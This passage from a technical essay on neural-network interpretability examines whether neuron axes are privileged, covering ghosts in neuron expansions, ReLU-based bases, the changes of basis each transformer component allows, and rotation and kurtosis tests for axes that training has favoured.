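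Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard tool, would return the rotated axes here, so an interpreter who relied on it would miss the sparse ones. PCA subtracts the mean of each column and finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. The two neurons are orthogonal, but their correlation is −0.6 because each has a mean of 1/4 and is zero whenever the other is above its mean. PCA removes this correlation by replacing the neurons with x/√2, which has a variance of 1/6, and |x|/√2, which has a variance of 1/24.

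However, the example doesn't show that the neurons are more meaningful. "How far x is to the right of zero" and "how far x is to the left" are reasonable descriptions, but so are "position" and "distance from zero". The example also depends on μ. If x is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, the second neuron is always zero, so the columns span only one dimension. The native axes are still a basis of the two-dimensional activation space, but the activations lie on a line.

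### One function from many sets of neurons

Some mathematicians study the family of all possible neurons σ(w·x + b) instead of the neurons of one network. Each is a ridge function, which *Ridges, Neural Networks, and the Radon Transform* (Unser, 2023) describes as a one-dimensional profile combined with a direction vector. Here the direction vector is w, which lies in the neuron's input space, and the function doesn't change as x moves perpendicular to w.

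Three such neurons make a hat, a function that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½, falls back to 0 at x = 1, and is zero everywhere else:

H(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − ½) + 2ReLU(x − 1)

The first term gives the function a slope of 2, the second changes the slope to −2, and the third returns it to 0. The third term is zero on the interval from 0 to 1, so *Nonlinear Approximation and (Deep) ReLU Networks* (Daubechies, DeVore and colleagues, 2019) uses only the first two.

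Three neurons that switch on in the opposite direction make the same hat:

H(x) = 2ReLU(−x) − 4ReLU(½ − x) + 2ReLU(1 − x)

At x = ½, for instance, both formulas give 2 × ½ = 1, the first from its first term and the second from its last. The formulas share no neurons, so subtracting one from the other gives a combination of six neurons, all with nonzero output weights, that equals zero for every x.

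Sonoda, Ishikawa and Ikeda (2021), in *Ghosts in Neural Networks*, study such cancellations in a network with one hidden layer and a neuron for every possible weight vector a and bias b. A function γ(a, b) takes the place of the output weights, and the network computes

S[γ](x) = ∫ γ(a, b) σ(a·x − b) da db

Although each neuron is nonlinear in a and b, S is linear in γ. Two weightings therefore give the same function exactly when their difference lies in the null space of S, the set of weightings that S maps to the zero function. These weightings are the "ghosts" of the title, and they form an infinite-dimensional space.

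Their method for finding weightings starts with an auxiliary function ρ of one variable. To represent a function f, they give the neuron with parameters a and b the weight

R(a, b) = ∫ f(x) ρ(a·x − b) dx

This formula is the ridgelet transform of f. The network then outputs c·f, where c depends on σ and ρ but not on f, so it computes f when c = 1. If c = 0, the weighting built from f is a ghost, and adding it to any other weighting leaves the output unchanged. Sonoda and colleagues prove that sums of such ghosts make up the whole null space. Exactly one of the weightings that represent f has the smallest norm, much as a vector has exactly one list of frame coefficients with the smallest sum of squares.

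They also tested this numerically with a sine wave and tanh neurons, which have an S-shaped nonlinearity. Two choices of ρ gave different weightings that reproduced the wave with typical errors of 0.0006 and 0.0007. The difference between the two weightings gave an output within about 0.001 of zero.

Finite networks can have approximate ghosts. The output weights of N neurons can be chosen so that their absolute values add up to 1 and the size of the output is at most a constant divided by √N. With 100 times as many neurons, this bound is ten times smaller. An exact ghost requires a coincidence like the one behind the two hats, so a particular finite set of neurons may have no exact ghost. For example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) cancel only if both weights are zero.

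Ghosts prevent us from working backwards from the function a network computes to the neurons it uses. Two networks can behave identically and have different neurons, so any case for a particular set of units needs evidence from inside the network. Ghosts don't make a network's activations ambiguous, because a given network has only one activation vector for each input.

### Ordered expansions and stable coefficients

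The Faber–Schauder system is a Schauder basis of the continuous functions on the interval from 0 to 1, with a function's largest absolute value as its norm. It consists of the constant 1, the function x, one hat function spanning the interval, two half as wide, four a quarter as wide, and so on. *A comparison of deep networks with ReLU activation function* (2018) notes that expanding a function in this system amounts to joining points on its graph with straight lines, on a grid that gets finer at each level.

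Each hat's coefficient is the function's value at the hat's midpoint minus the average of its values at the hat's two ends. For x², the function x has a coefficient of 1, the first hat has −1/4, the next two have −1/16 each, and the next four have −1/64 each. Stopping after those seven hats leaves an error of at most 1/256, or about 0.004. Adding more hats reduces the error further without changing the earlier coefficients.

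Ganesh, Bose and Rajagopalan (2025), in *Schauder Bases for C[0,1] Using ReLU, Softplus and Two Sigmoidal Functions*, point out that this last property would be useful in a network, because one could widen the network and keep the weights it already had. But the list of single ReLUs they propose as a basis isn't one, because once the hats are split into separate neurons, expansions are no longer unique. On the interval from 0 to 1, the list includes x, 2x and 4x, so even the function x has more than one expansion.

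Removing the duplicates would still leave the coefficients unstable. *Why Shallow Networks Struggle to Approximate and Learn High Frequencies* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compares hats with single ReLUs that bend at the same points. The two sets span the same functions, but neighbouring ReLUs are nearly identical. On the interval from −1 to 1, ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 0.1) are only 5 degrees apart, while neighbouring hats of equal width are about 76 degrees apart. The paper measures the effect using the Gram matrix, which contains the inner products of all the pairs. The matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, measures how badly small errors can distort the coefficients. It stays bounded for evenly spaced hats, but for n evenly spaced ReLUs it grows at least as fast as n³, so doubling the number of neurons makes it roughly eight times as large or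 more.

Candès (1999), in *Harmonic Analysis of Neural Networks*, sought a stable way to choose the coefficients when representing functions of many variables as sums of neurons. Existing methods added one neuron at a time, always the one that reduced the error most. These methods converge, but their coefficients can jump when the target function changes slightly. Candès replaced the usual S-shaped nonlinearity with one that oscillates, and called the resulting neurons ridgelets. With n inputs, the nonlinearity needs about n/2 vanishing moments, meaning that its integral is zero, as are the integrals of the nonlinearity multiplied by t, t² and so on. The sigmoid has no vanishing moments, but its derivatives of high enough order have enough of them.

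With slightly stronger conditions on the nonlinearity, a countable set of ridgelets forms a frame for functions on a cube. Their weights and biases lie on a fixed grid that becomes finer as the ridgelets become narrower. If the width halves at each scale, the number of weight directions for n inputs grows by a factor of 2^(n−1) per scale, which is 512 for ten inputs. The frame gives stable coefficients, but we compute them by taking inner products with the dual functions. These are not ridge functions, so no single neuron in the frame measures its own coefficient.

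Later work relaxed the conditions on the nonlinearity. *The ridgelet transform of distributions* (2013) recovers functions with nonlinearities that don't oscillate, such as a Gaussian bump, and *Neural Network with Unbounded Activation Functions* (2015) extends the method to ReLU. Both rely on integrals over all neurons, so they show that suitable weightings exist but don't give a countable frame or select one weighting from the many that ghosts allow.

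### Riesz bases made of ReLU networks

ReLU networks can also produce a Riesz basis, which has unique and stable coefficients. Daubechies and colleagues replaced the cosine and sine with triangle waves C(x) and S(x), which rise and fall in straight lines between −1 and 1. The constant 1, together with √3 C(kx) and √3 S(kx) for every positive integer k, forms a Riesz basis of L² on the interval from 0 to 1. Its functions are almost perpendicular. For example, with the factor √3 included, C(x) has an inner product of 0 with C(2x) and 1/9 with C(3x).

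Schneider and Vybíral (2023), in *A multivariate Riesz basis of ReLU neural networks*, extended the system to any number of inputs by replacing kx with α·x, where α is a list of whole numbers whose first nonzero entry is positive. They showed that the squared length of any combination is between 1/2 and 3/2 times the sum of its squared coefficients. Billner and Schneider (2026), in *Schauder and Riesz Bases for Higher-Dimensional Lebesgue Spaces*, raised the lower constant to 2/3. The constants do not depend on the number of inputs.

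These results don't show that the neurons of a trained network form such a basis. Each element of the Riesz basis is the output of a whole network. To produce C(kx), Daubechies and colleagues set the weights by hand in a network at least six neurons wide, whose depth grows like the logarithm of k. A trained layer also has finitely many neurons, so it can't span an infinite-dimensional function space.

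The data distribution also matters. The constants 2/3 and 3/2 are for inputs spread evenly over the cube, and real data are not spread evenly. Suppose there is one input variable, x, and all the data lie between 0 and ¼. Then C(x) = 1 − 4x and S(x) = 4x, so C(x) + S(x) = 1. On this data, the basis functions 1, C and S are linearly dependent, so their coefficients are no longer unique.

The limited evidence from trained neurons points the other way. *ReLUs Are Sufficient for Learning Implicit Neural Representations* (2024) examines networks that store a signal, such as an image, by mapping coordinates to values. With ordinary ReLU neurons, the Gram matrix remained badly conditioned throughout training. Tying ReLUs together in fixed groups that form small wavelets kept it well conditioned, and training converged faster. So stable coefficients came from a constraint the designers imposed rather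 than from ordinary training. These networks are small and have few inputs, so language models may behave differently.

### What each notion claims about a network

Calling the neurons a basis in the ordinary sense means only that every activation vector has a unique list of d coordinates. This is also true of any rotated axes, and even of a network with random weights, so it is not evidence that any individual neuron is meaningful.

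Calling the units an ordered expansion is a stronger, testable claim. It requires a fixed order in which the first few units account for most of the activations, or most of the network's behaviour, and the error shrinks as we add more. The numbering of neurons is arbitrary, so an interpreter has to choose an order and measure the error on new inputs. PCA gives an order by ranking directions by variance. In the example with ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), keeping x/√2 and replacing |x|/√2 with its mean preserves 80% of the variance, compared with 50% for keeping either neuron and replacing the other with its mean.

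Judging by sparsity reverses that ranking, because we can then keep a different unit for each input. One neuron reproduces any activation vector in the example exactly, whereas keeping only one rotated coordinate always loses half of the vector's squared length. The neurons are therefore better for explaining each input briefly, even though the rotated axes are better for finding one short list of units that works for all inputs.

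A redundant dictionary can include both sets of axes, but then the interpreter needs a rule for choosing coefficients, as with the Mercedes-Benz frame. At x = 0.6, for example, the activation vector (0.6, 0) is 0.6 times the first neuron's axis, but it is also the sum of the two rotated axes, each multiplied by about 0.42. Someone who claims that a network uses a redundant dictionary therefore has to justify both the vectors and the rule.

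## Checking which changes of basis the architecture allows

We can check whether a network's architecture privileges a set of axes by changing the coordinates of the activations at some point in the network and seeing whether we can adjust the neighbouring weights to compensate. If we can, the same architecture can compute the same function with the new axes, so it gives no reason to prefer the old ones. The check needs only the layers' formulas, not data, and its result differs between parts of a transformer.

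### ReLU layers

In an MLP block, let z = W_in x + b_in be the input to the nonlinearity σ. Multiplying W_in and b_in by an invertible matrix A replaces z with Az. We can undo the change if some invertible matrix B satisfies

σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z

because replacing W_out with W_out B⁻¹ then restores the original MLP output. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, call the set of all such A the intertwiner group of σ, and work it out for several nonlinearities.

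Rotations generally do not commute with ReLU. For example, rotating z = (1, −1) by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), and rotating that gives (0.71, 0.71).

B could differ from A, so we should check that no B works. Putting z = (1, 0) into the equation shows that B must send (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71). Putting in z = (1, −1), which ReLU turns into (1, 0), shows that B must also send (1, 0) to (1.41, 0), and no matrix can do both.

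The only changes that pass for ReLU are permutations of the neurons combined with positive rescaling. To see why, let e_j be the unit vector along axis j:

1. ReLU turns −e_j into zero, so it must also turn −Ae_j into zero. Column j of A therefore has no negative entries.
2. If z has no negative entries, neither does Az. ReLU leaves both unchanged, so Az = Bz, and therefore B = A.
3. Suppose some row of A had positive entries a and b in columns j and k. For z = e_j − e_k, the right side of the equation has the entry a in that row, while the left side has ReLU(a − b), which is smaller. So each row has only one nonzero entry.
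4. A is invertible, so these entries are all in different columns.

Godfrey and colleagues also show that we can recover the neuron axes from the allowed changes of basis. If every allowed change maps a finite set of rays to itself, all of those rays lie along neuron axes.

We can't compare raw activations between ReLU neurons, because each neuron can be rescaled without changing the network's output. For example, multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 makes its activations ten times larger. Multiplying each activation by the length of the neuron's output column gives a fairer comparison, because the result is the size of what the neuron adds to the residual stream.

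Other elementwise nonlinearities also single out the native axes. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024) restates a theorem by Godfrey and colleagues that, under mild conditions on a nonlinear σ, every allowed A is a permutation combined with a separate rescaling of each coordinate. *Relative Representations* (2024) lists GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU used in GPT-2, among the functions with this property.

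The activation function determines which rescalings are allowed. The sigmoid and GELU allow none, while tanh allows changes of sign because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t). For GELU, doubling the input from 1 to 2 multiplies the output by 2.32, but doubling it from 2 to 4 multiplies the output by only 2.05, so no constant factor applied to the output can undo the doubling.

### Gated MLPs

Many recent language models, including Llama 3, use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of the same input:

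h = σ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

Here ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, and σ is usually SiLU, a smooth function similar to GELU. A neuron with gate weights g and up weights u has activation σ(g·x)(u·x). The sign of this activation is arbitrary, because negating u negates the activation, and negating the neuron's column in W_out then restores the MLP output.

For example, suppose g·x = 2 and u·x = 0.5. SiLU(2) is 1.76, so the activation is 0.88. Replacing u with −u changes the activation to −0.88, but the network's output stays the same if we also negate the output column. We can multiply u by any nonzero number in this way, as long as we divide the output column by the same number. We can't rescale the gate weights this way, because SiLU(−t) isn't a constant multiple of SiLU(t).

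An interpreter who looks only at the inputs with the largest positive activations could miss half of what a gated neuron does. It is safer to look at both extremes, and to match neurons between networks by the absolute value of their correlation.

Rotations still fail because a rotated coordinate would be a sum of two products with different gates, which one gated neuron generally can't compute. The exception is a pair of neurons with identical gate weights, whose activations we can rotate by rotating their up weights.

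To tell whether a rotation of h is harmless, we have to check the weights on both sides of h. Multiplying W_out by the inverse rotation cancels the rotation, but something still has to rotate h first. *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that we can't fully absorb that rotation into the weights before the nonlinearity.

### The residual stream without normalisation

The residual stream has no nonlinearity of its own. Blocks read from it and write to it using matrices, so we can choose any invertible matrix M and change the weights as follows:

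1. Multiply everything that writes to the stream by M. This includes the token embeddings, any learned position embeddings, and the output matrices and output biases of the attention and MLP blocks.
2. Multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by M⁻¹ on the right. This includes the query, key and value matrices, W_in, and the final matrix that turns the stream into predictions.

The stream that was r is now Mr. A block that computed W_in r now computes W_in M⁻¹Mr, which is the same vector. Every nonlinearity therefore has the same input as before, so every block writes M times what it used to write, and the running sum is still M times the old one.

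For example, suppose the stream is (3, 1) and a neuron reads it with the weights (1, 2), which gives 3 + 2 = 5. If M sends (x, y) to (2x, x + y), the stream becomes (6, 4). The neuron's new weights are (−0.5, 2), and the reading is still −3 + 8 = 5.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses this argument to claim that the residual stream has no privileged basis. M must be the same at every layer because the stream is a running sum.

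### What normalisation changes

In practice, transformers normalise the residual stream before passing it to each block. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues ignore this step because normalisation is a fixed affine map (multiplication by a matrix, then addition of a constant vector) apart from a scaling that varies with the input. But that scaling restricts the allowed changes of basis from all invertible maps to rotations.

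RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which is its length divided by √d. A rotation Q preserves length, so

RMSNorm(Qr) = Q RMSNorm(r)

and the next matrix can undo Q as before. Multiplying the whole stream by one positive constant is also harmless, since RMSNorm removes it (apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero).

Other maps fail because they change the lengths of different vectors by different factors. If we double the first coordinate, (3, 4) grows from length 5 to 7.21, while (0, 4) keeps its length. If we then undo the doubling after RMSNorm, (3, 4) ends up at 69% of its correct size and (0, 4) at its correct size, so no fixed change to the weights can give both vectors the correct size.

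Most models also multiply each normalised coordinate by its own learned gain. A rotation doesn't commute with this step, but the gains don't tie the model to its native axes, because we can move them into the matrix that always follows. We multiply each column of that matrix by the corresponding gain and set all the gains to 1. *QuaRot* (2024) does this before rotating a model, using an invariance theorem it credits to Ashkboos and colleagues. If the model uses the same matrix for its token embeddings and its final predictions, we first need to give each use its own copy, because only the copy used for predictions should absorb the gains.

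LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates before rescaling. This removes the vector's component along the all-ones direction, (1, 1, …, 1)/√d, so the architecture treats that direction specially. *KroQuant* (2026) compared RMSNorm and LayerNorm by applying a random rotation to 64-coordinate vectors, normalising them and rotating them back. The largest error in any coordinate was 0.0000017 with RMSNorm and 0.92 with LayerNorm.

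This doesn't help anyone who wants to read single coordinates, because the all-ones direction makes the same angle with every native axis, 89.1 degrees in a stream of 4,096 coordinates. The architecture still allows rotations that keep this direction fixed, and they can freely mix the 4,095 dimensions perpendicular to it.

We can remove the special direction. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to rewrite a LayerNorm transformer as an equivalent RMSNorm one by moving the mean subtraction into adjacent matrices. If every matrix and bias that writes to the stream has its mean removed, the stream's mean is always zero, so the normalization no longer needs to subtract it and the architecture allows all rotations.

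### Running the check on a trained model

A derivation like this is easy to get wrong, so it is worth testing on actual weights by drawing a random rotation, adjusting every reader and writer to match, and comparing the outputs with the original ones. Elhage and colleagues did this in a 2023 study, using a model whose normalisation had a single gain instead of one per coordinate. The rotation usually raised the loss, but the changes were tiny compared with the baseline of 3.02 and smaller than the differences between random seeds.

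A large change in the outputs usually means a mistake, such as a forgotten bias or position embedding, or gains left in place. A failed run doesn't prove that the architecture forbids the rotation, since a different choice of neighbouring weights might have worked. Proving that requires an argument like the one for ReLU. A successful run with a random rotation is strong evidence that the architecture allows rotations in general.

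Passing this check also doesn't show how the network arrived at its weights. Training can still favour axes that the architecture leaves arbitrary, as the outlier coordinates in this model suggest.

### MLP outputs and attention heads

The MLP output is added to the residual stream, so it allows the same changes of basis as the stream. Activations collected after W_out instead of before it therefore have coordinates that don't correspond to individual neurons. Each neuron still has a direction in the stream, given by its column of W_out, but that direction generally doesn't lie along a coordinate axis.

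An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. The dot products of queries and keys determine how much weight each earlier token gets, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values, multiplied by an output matrix. Since a weighted sum is linear, we can apply any invertible matrix to the values and undo it in the output matrix. We can also apply any invertible matrix to the queries if we apply the inverse of its transpose to the keys, because every query-key dot product stays the same. The coordinates of a head's queries, keys and values are therefore arbitrary.

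Each attention head has its own attention weights, so we can reorder the heads but can't generally mix values from different ones. In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) cite a theorem that reordering heads and changing basis within each head are the only symmetries of basic attention, for all but exceptional weights. They then extend the theorem to attention with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which many current models use.

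RoPE groups the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. A change of basis must commute with these rotations, so it can only rotate and rescale each pair separately. For a head with 128 coordinates, this reduces the number of free parameters for queries and keys from 16,384 to 128. The architecture therefore privileges 64 planes but no axes within them. Values don't pass through RoPE, so they still allow any invertible change of basis.

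Many models also let several query heads share one set of keys and values. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) points out that all the heads in such a group must use the same change of basis. This reduces the number of independent choices of basis but still doesn't single out any coordinate.

We can make all of these changes at once. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves that a transformer block with a rotated residual stream, rotated heads and reordered MLP neurons produces the rotated version of its original output.

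### When two networks must share their axes

So far we have compared a network with rewritten copies of itself. Two networks trained separately on the same task might not be rewritten copies of each other, and their neurons might not match at all. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves that under certain conditions the neurons have to match.

Two networks, A and B, are weakly aligned at a layer if a single one-to-one affine map turns the vector entering A's nonlinearity into the one entering B's whenever both networks receive the same input. They are strongly aligned if each coordinate of A's vector is also a multiple of one coordinate of B's, and no two of A's coordinates are matched to the same one. By the theorem, two networks that are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers are strongly aligned at the earlier one if the task uses every neuron in it. This holds for ReLU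 and for softplus, log(1 + eᵗ), a smooth version of ReLU.

The proof for ReLU relies on kinks, the places where a function's slope changes abruptly. Suppose A has two neurons in the earlier layer, with inputs z_1 and z_2. The input to the next layer is a function of z_1 and z_2 with kinks only on the lines z_1 = 0 and z_2 = 0, where one of the ReLUs switches on or off.

If B's vector is A's rotated by 45 degrees, B has kinks on the lines z_1 = z_2 and z_1 = −z_2. At z = (1, 1), for instance, B has a kink and A doesn't. An affine map can't create a kink, and it can't remove one without mapping different vectors to the same point, so the two networks can't be weakly aligned at the next layer.

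Weak alignment at both layers therefore forces the kinks to coincide. If one of B's inputs is zero on the same line as one of A's, the two are multiples of each other, as the theorem states. The multiple can be negative, because a kink's position is the same whichever side the neuron is active on. Softplus has no kinks, so the proof uses its curvature instead, and the matched inputs must be equal.

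The argument works only for neurons that put a kink in the network's function. A ReLU neuron whose input is positive on all the data is linear on that data, so nothing distinguishes its axis from other directions. Yamins and Nayebi count a ReLU neuron as used if its input crosses zero on the data, its output weights aren't all zero, and no other neuron has its kink in the same place.

They measure a task's difficulty by m(ε), the smallest number of neurons that a network of the given architecture must use in the layer to reach a loss of ε. If A reaches that loss and its layer has d neurons, at least a fraction m(ε)/d of them have a match in B. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, at least 60% are guaranteed a match if the task requires 600 neurons, but only 1% if it requires 10.

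A further theorem starts from a weaker assumption. If two networks are weakly aligned at a late layer and have no redundant neurons, then for all but exceptional weights they are strongly aligned at the earlier layers. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that networks that solve hard tasks without waste will probably converge on the same axes.

Real networks break the theorem's assumptions in several ways. Separately trained networks almost never agree exactly up to an affine map. A version of the theorem covers approximate agreement, but its guarantee depends on a constant that nobody has calculated for a real architecture. Large networks may also have many redundant neurons, and training might tend to produce the exceptional weights. Yamins and Nayebi suspect that m(ε) is often a sizeable fraction of the layer's width, but they haven't measured it. They suggest doing so by pruning neurons or retraining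 with narrower layers.

The available evidence shows less matching between networks than the ideal theorem predicts. Godfrey and colleagues connected the early layers of one image classifier to the late layers of another, trained from a different random start. With a trained affine map in between, the combined network was nearly as accurate as the originals. When the map could only permute and positively rescale neurons, the network did noticeably worse, though its accuracy fell by less than 10% at all but one layer. Gurnee and colleagues found that only about 1.3% of neurons in GPT-2 recurred across models by a strict criterion. This is also hard to explain if the theorem's conditions nearly hold and the task needs most of the neurons.

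In transformers, the theorem extends to MLP neurons and, with extra assumptions, to whole attention heads, but not to residual coordinates. Rewriting a network with a dense matrix M gives a second network that is perfectly weakly aligned with the first but generally shares none of its residual axes. Yamins and Nayebi use this to explain Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla's finding that vision transformers match well when the comparison allows rotations, but poorly when it allows only permutations. Those comparisons used the residual stream, and the theory predicts better matches among MLP neurons. The proofs don't yet cover the neurons in most language models, because Yamins and Nayebi only sketch an argument for GELU and don't treat gated neurons.

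### Replacing the elementwise nonlinearity

If elementwise nonlinearities make the native axes special, changing the nonlinearity should change which axes the activations favour. Bird tested this on small autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their input after passing it through a narrow layer. Bird trained them using gradient descent with momentum rather than Adam, because Adam itself treats the native axes specially.

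*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) tested networks whose nonlinearity applied tanh along a chosen set of vectors instead of the native axes. One network, trained on handwritten digits, had 24 neurons and 48 of these vectors. Bird swept a cone of about 26 degrees around the planes through pairs of the vectors and counted the activation vectors inside it. After training, the activations clustered around the chosen vectors, and Bird saw no alignment with the native axes. The layer had no nonlinearity immediately before it, so tanh could not have produced the clusters just by squashing the values.

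A follow-up, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (Bird, 2025), removed the special directions altogether. It compared ordinary tanh with a version that rescales the whole vector:

f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) x/‖x‖

The two functions agree along the native axes, where both turn (1, 0) into (0.76, 0). They differ between the axes, where ordinary tanh turns (1, 1) into (0.76, 0.76) and the new function turns it into (0.63, 0.63). Rotating the new function's input rotates its output in the same way, so every rotation passes the architectural test.

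The activations tended to form discrete clusters around the axes with ordinary tanh, but to stay spread out continuously with the rotation-symmetric version. Bird found a similar contrast with variants of leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. There were also early signs that the clustering made reconstruction worse, so some of the structure that interpreters find along neuron axes may come from the nonlinearity rather than the data. These networks are far smaller than language models, where the optimiser and the normalisation also affect the axes.

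Godfrey and colleagues ran a related experiment on larger image classifiers. They rotated the axes and counted how many units matched a list of human concepts. In a standard ResNet-50, which applies ReLU to its residual stream, the number of interpretable units fell with rotation. When they trained a version without that ReLU, the number no longer fell, and in ConvNeXt, which also lacks it, the number rose. The comparison is imperfect because the two networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units on any axes, but it agrees with Bird's result that the advantage of the native axes depends on the nonlinearity.

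### Allowed changes in each part of a transformer

In the table below, "yes" means the architecture singles out the individual axes, which is a reason to try reading them one at a time. It doesn't mean each axis carries a single feature.

| Place | Allowed changes of basis | Does the architecture alone justify reading single coordinates? |
|---|---|---|
| MLP activations, ReLU | Permutations and positive rescaling | Yes, but scales are arbitrary |
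| MLP activations, GELU | Permutations | Yes |
| MLP activations, gated | Permutations and any nonzero rescaling | Yes, but signs and scales are arbitrary |
| Residual stream, no normalisation | Any invertible map, the same at every layer | No |
| Residual stream, RMSNorm | Rotations and one overall rescaling, once the next weights absorb the gains | No |
| Residual stream, LayerNorm | As for RMSNorm, but rotations must preserve the all-ones direction unless the writing weights absorb the mean subtraction | No |
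| MLP output | Same as the residual stream | No |
| Values in an attention head | Any invertible map within the head | No, only whole heads |
| Queries and keys, no RoPE | Any invertible map on the queries, with a matching map on the keys | No, only whole heads |
| Queries and keys, RoPE | Rotation and rescaling of each coordinate pair, with a matching change to the keys | No, only pairs of coordinates |

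## Testing whether training has favoured the native axes

A transformer's architecture does not favour the native axes of the residual stream, but training can. Researchers use two tests to find out whether it has. The rotation test checks whether single native axes match an outside target better than rotated axes do. The kurtosis test uses only the activations and checks whether a few coordinates take extreme values.

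### The rotation test

The target is a second table of numbers, with one row for each input the network was run on. Its columns can be the units of another network, brain responses, or labels such as whether a sentence is grammatical. De Varda and colleagues run the test in five steps:

1. Choose a layer and a target, and split the inputs into training (60%), validation (20%) and test (20%) sets.
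2. On the training set, match each column of the target to the native axis that correlates with it most strongly, whether positively or negatively.
3. On the test set, measure the correlation of each matched pair, reversing its sign if the training correlation was negative. The average over the target's columns is the native score.
4. Rotate the activations at random and repeat steps 2 and 3. The average over ten rotations is the random score.
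5. Use gradient descent on the training set to look for the rotation with the highest score, and stop where the validation score peaks. The score of that rotation on the test set is the optimum.

If the native score equals the random score, the axes are arbitrary for this target. If it equals the optimum, the search found no better rotation.

For example, suppose a layer has two uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, and the target is one label, which has a correlation of 0.6 with the first neuron and 0.2 with the second. The native score is 0.6. The best possible axis mixes the neurons in the ratio 3 to 1 and has a correlation of √(0.6² + 0.2²), or 0.63. Random rotations score 0.57 on average, so the native axes are better than a typical rotation but worse than the best one.

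Step 5 needs held-out data because rotations are so flexible. A rotation of 768 coordinates has 294,528 free parameters, and de Varda and colleagues fitted theirs to fewer than 400 sentences when comparing models, few enough that a rotation could match them by chance. Related inputs also have to stay in the same set, or the test sentences will resemble the ones used for fitting. When the target was brain data, de Varda and colleagues kept all the sentences of a passage together. Even with a sound split, gradient descent may miss the best rotation, so the true optimum could be higher than the reported one.

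The matching rule in step 2 lets several columns of the target share one axis. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) shows that such rules make a wide network look similar to everything. Suppose networks X and Y have three neurons each, all six uncorrelated, and network Z has copies of all six. Matching either X or Y to Z gives a perfect score, although X and Y have nothing in common. The paper's own measure gives the neurons within each network equal total weight and lets a neuron divide its weight among several partners, so X against Z scores 0.5. The bias towards wide networks matters less in a rotation test, because the native and rotated versions of a layer have the same number of axes.

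Smaller choices can also distort the result. In the late layers of the largest GPT-2 model, all the coordinates share one strong component with the same sign. Matching only on positive correlations would give the rotated axes an unfair advantage, because they carry this component with both signs and can match a target that falls as it rises, which the native axes can't. De Varda and colleagues avoid this by using absolute correlations. They also leave out each sentence's first token and any final punctuation mark, because in most of the models these tokens had activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest, which inflated the results.

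A native score above the random score shows that training is responsible only if the advantage is missing or smaller in an untrained copy of the network. Even then, it doesn't show that each axis has a single meaning. A null result applies only to the target used. If the target is another network, it could also mean that the other network's axes are the arbitrary ones.

### The kurtosis test

The kurtosis test comes from the 2023 study in which Elhage and colleagues examined extreme values in the residual stream. It treats the d coordinates of one token's activation vector as a sample of d numbers x_i with mean m, and computes

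kurtosis = average of (x_i − m)⁴ / (average of (x_i − m)²)²

The result is then averaged over many tokens. This calculation runs along the rows of the activation table, but Gurnee and colleagues worked down the columns when they measured the kurtosis of individual neurons, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

The test rests on a short argument:

1. If the network has no favoured axes, each feature points in a random direction.
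2. In a high-dimensional space, the coordinates of a random direction look like independent draws from a Gaussian distribution.
3. An activation vector is a weighted sum of such directions, and a weighted sum of independent Gaussian variables is Gaussian.
4. A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3, so the coordinates should have a kurtosis of about 3.

Suppose a vector has 1,280 coordinates, where one is 20 and the rest are drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The average square is (1,279 + 400)/1,280, or about 1.31. The average fourth power is (1,279 × 3 + 160,000)/1,280, or about 128. Dividing 128 by 1.31² gives a kurtosis of about 74, and subtracting the mean first barely changes it. A random rotation spreads the large value across all the coordinates, so it contributes only about 0.56 to a typical one, and the kurtosis falls to about 3. Some researchers report excess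 kurtosis, which is the kurtosis minus 3, or about 71 here.

Calculating the rotated value on real activations as well is a useful check on the code. Elhage and colleagues got almost exactly 3 after rotating their activations.

A kurtosis well above 3 shows that the axes are special, but axes can also be special when the kurtosis is 3. This would happen if every coordinate represented a different feature and the features had Gaussian strengths. A rotation test with the right labels would detect these axes. Elhage and colleagues consider this case unlikely because they expect features to be sparse.

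A high kurtosis also gives little information about most of the coordinates. In the example, a single coordinate produces the whole effect. Without it, the other 1,279 have a kurtosis of 3, so this measure can't distinguish them from random directions. A kurtosis of 74 therefore doesn't justify reading every coordinate separately or show what the large coordinate means.

### Neurons and random directions in image classifiers

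Two early comparisons of neurons with random directions, both made before transformers existed, reached opposite conclusions. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took a network trained on handwritten digits and found the test images that most activated a given neuron. These images usually had something in common, such as a round stroke at the bottom. The images with the largest activations along a random direction looked just as alike. The result was similar for AlexNet, a classifier of photographs. The researchers concluded that information in the higher layers belongs to the activation space as a whole rather than to individual neurons.

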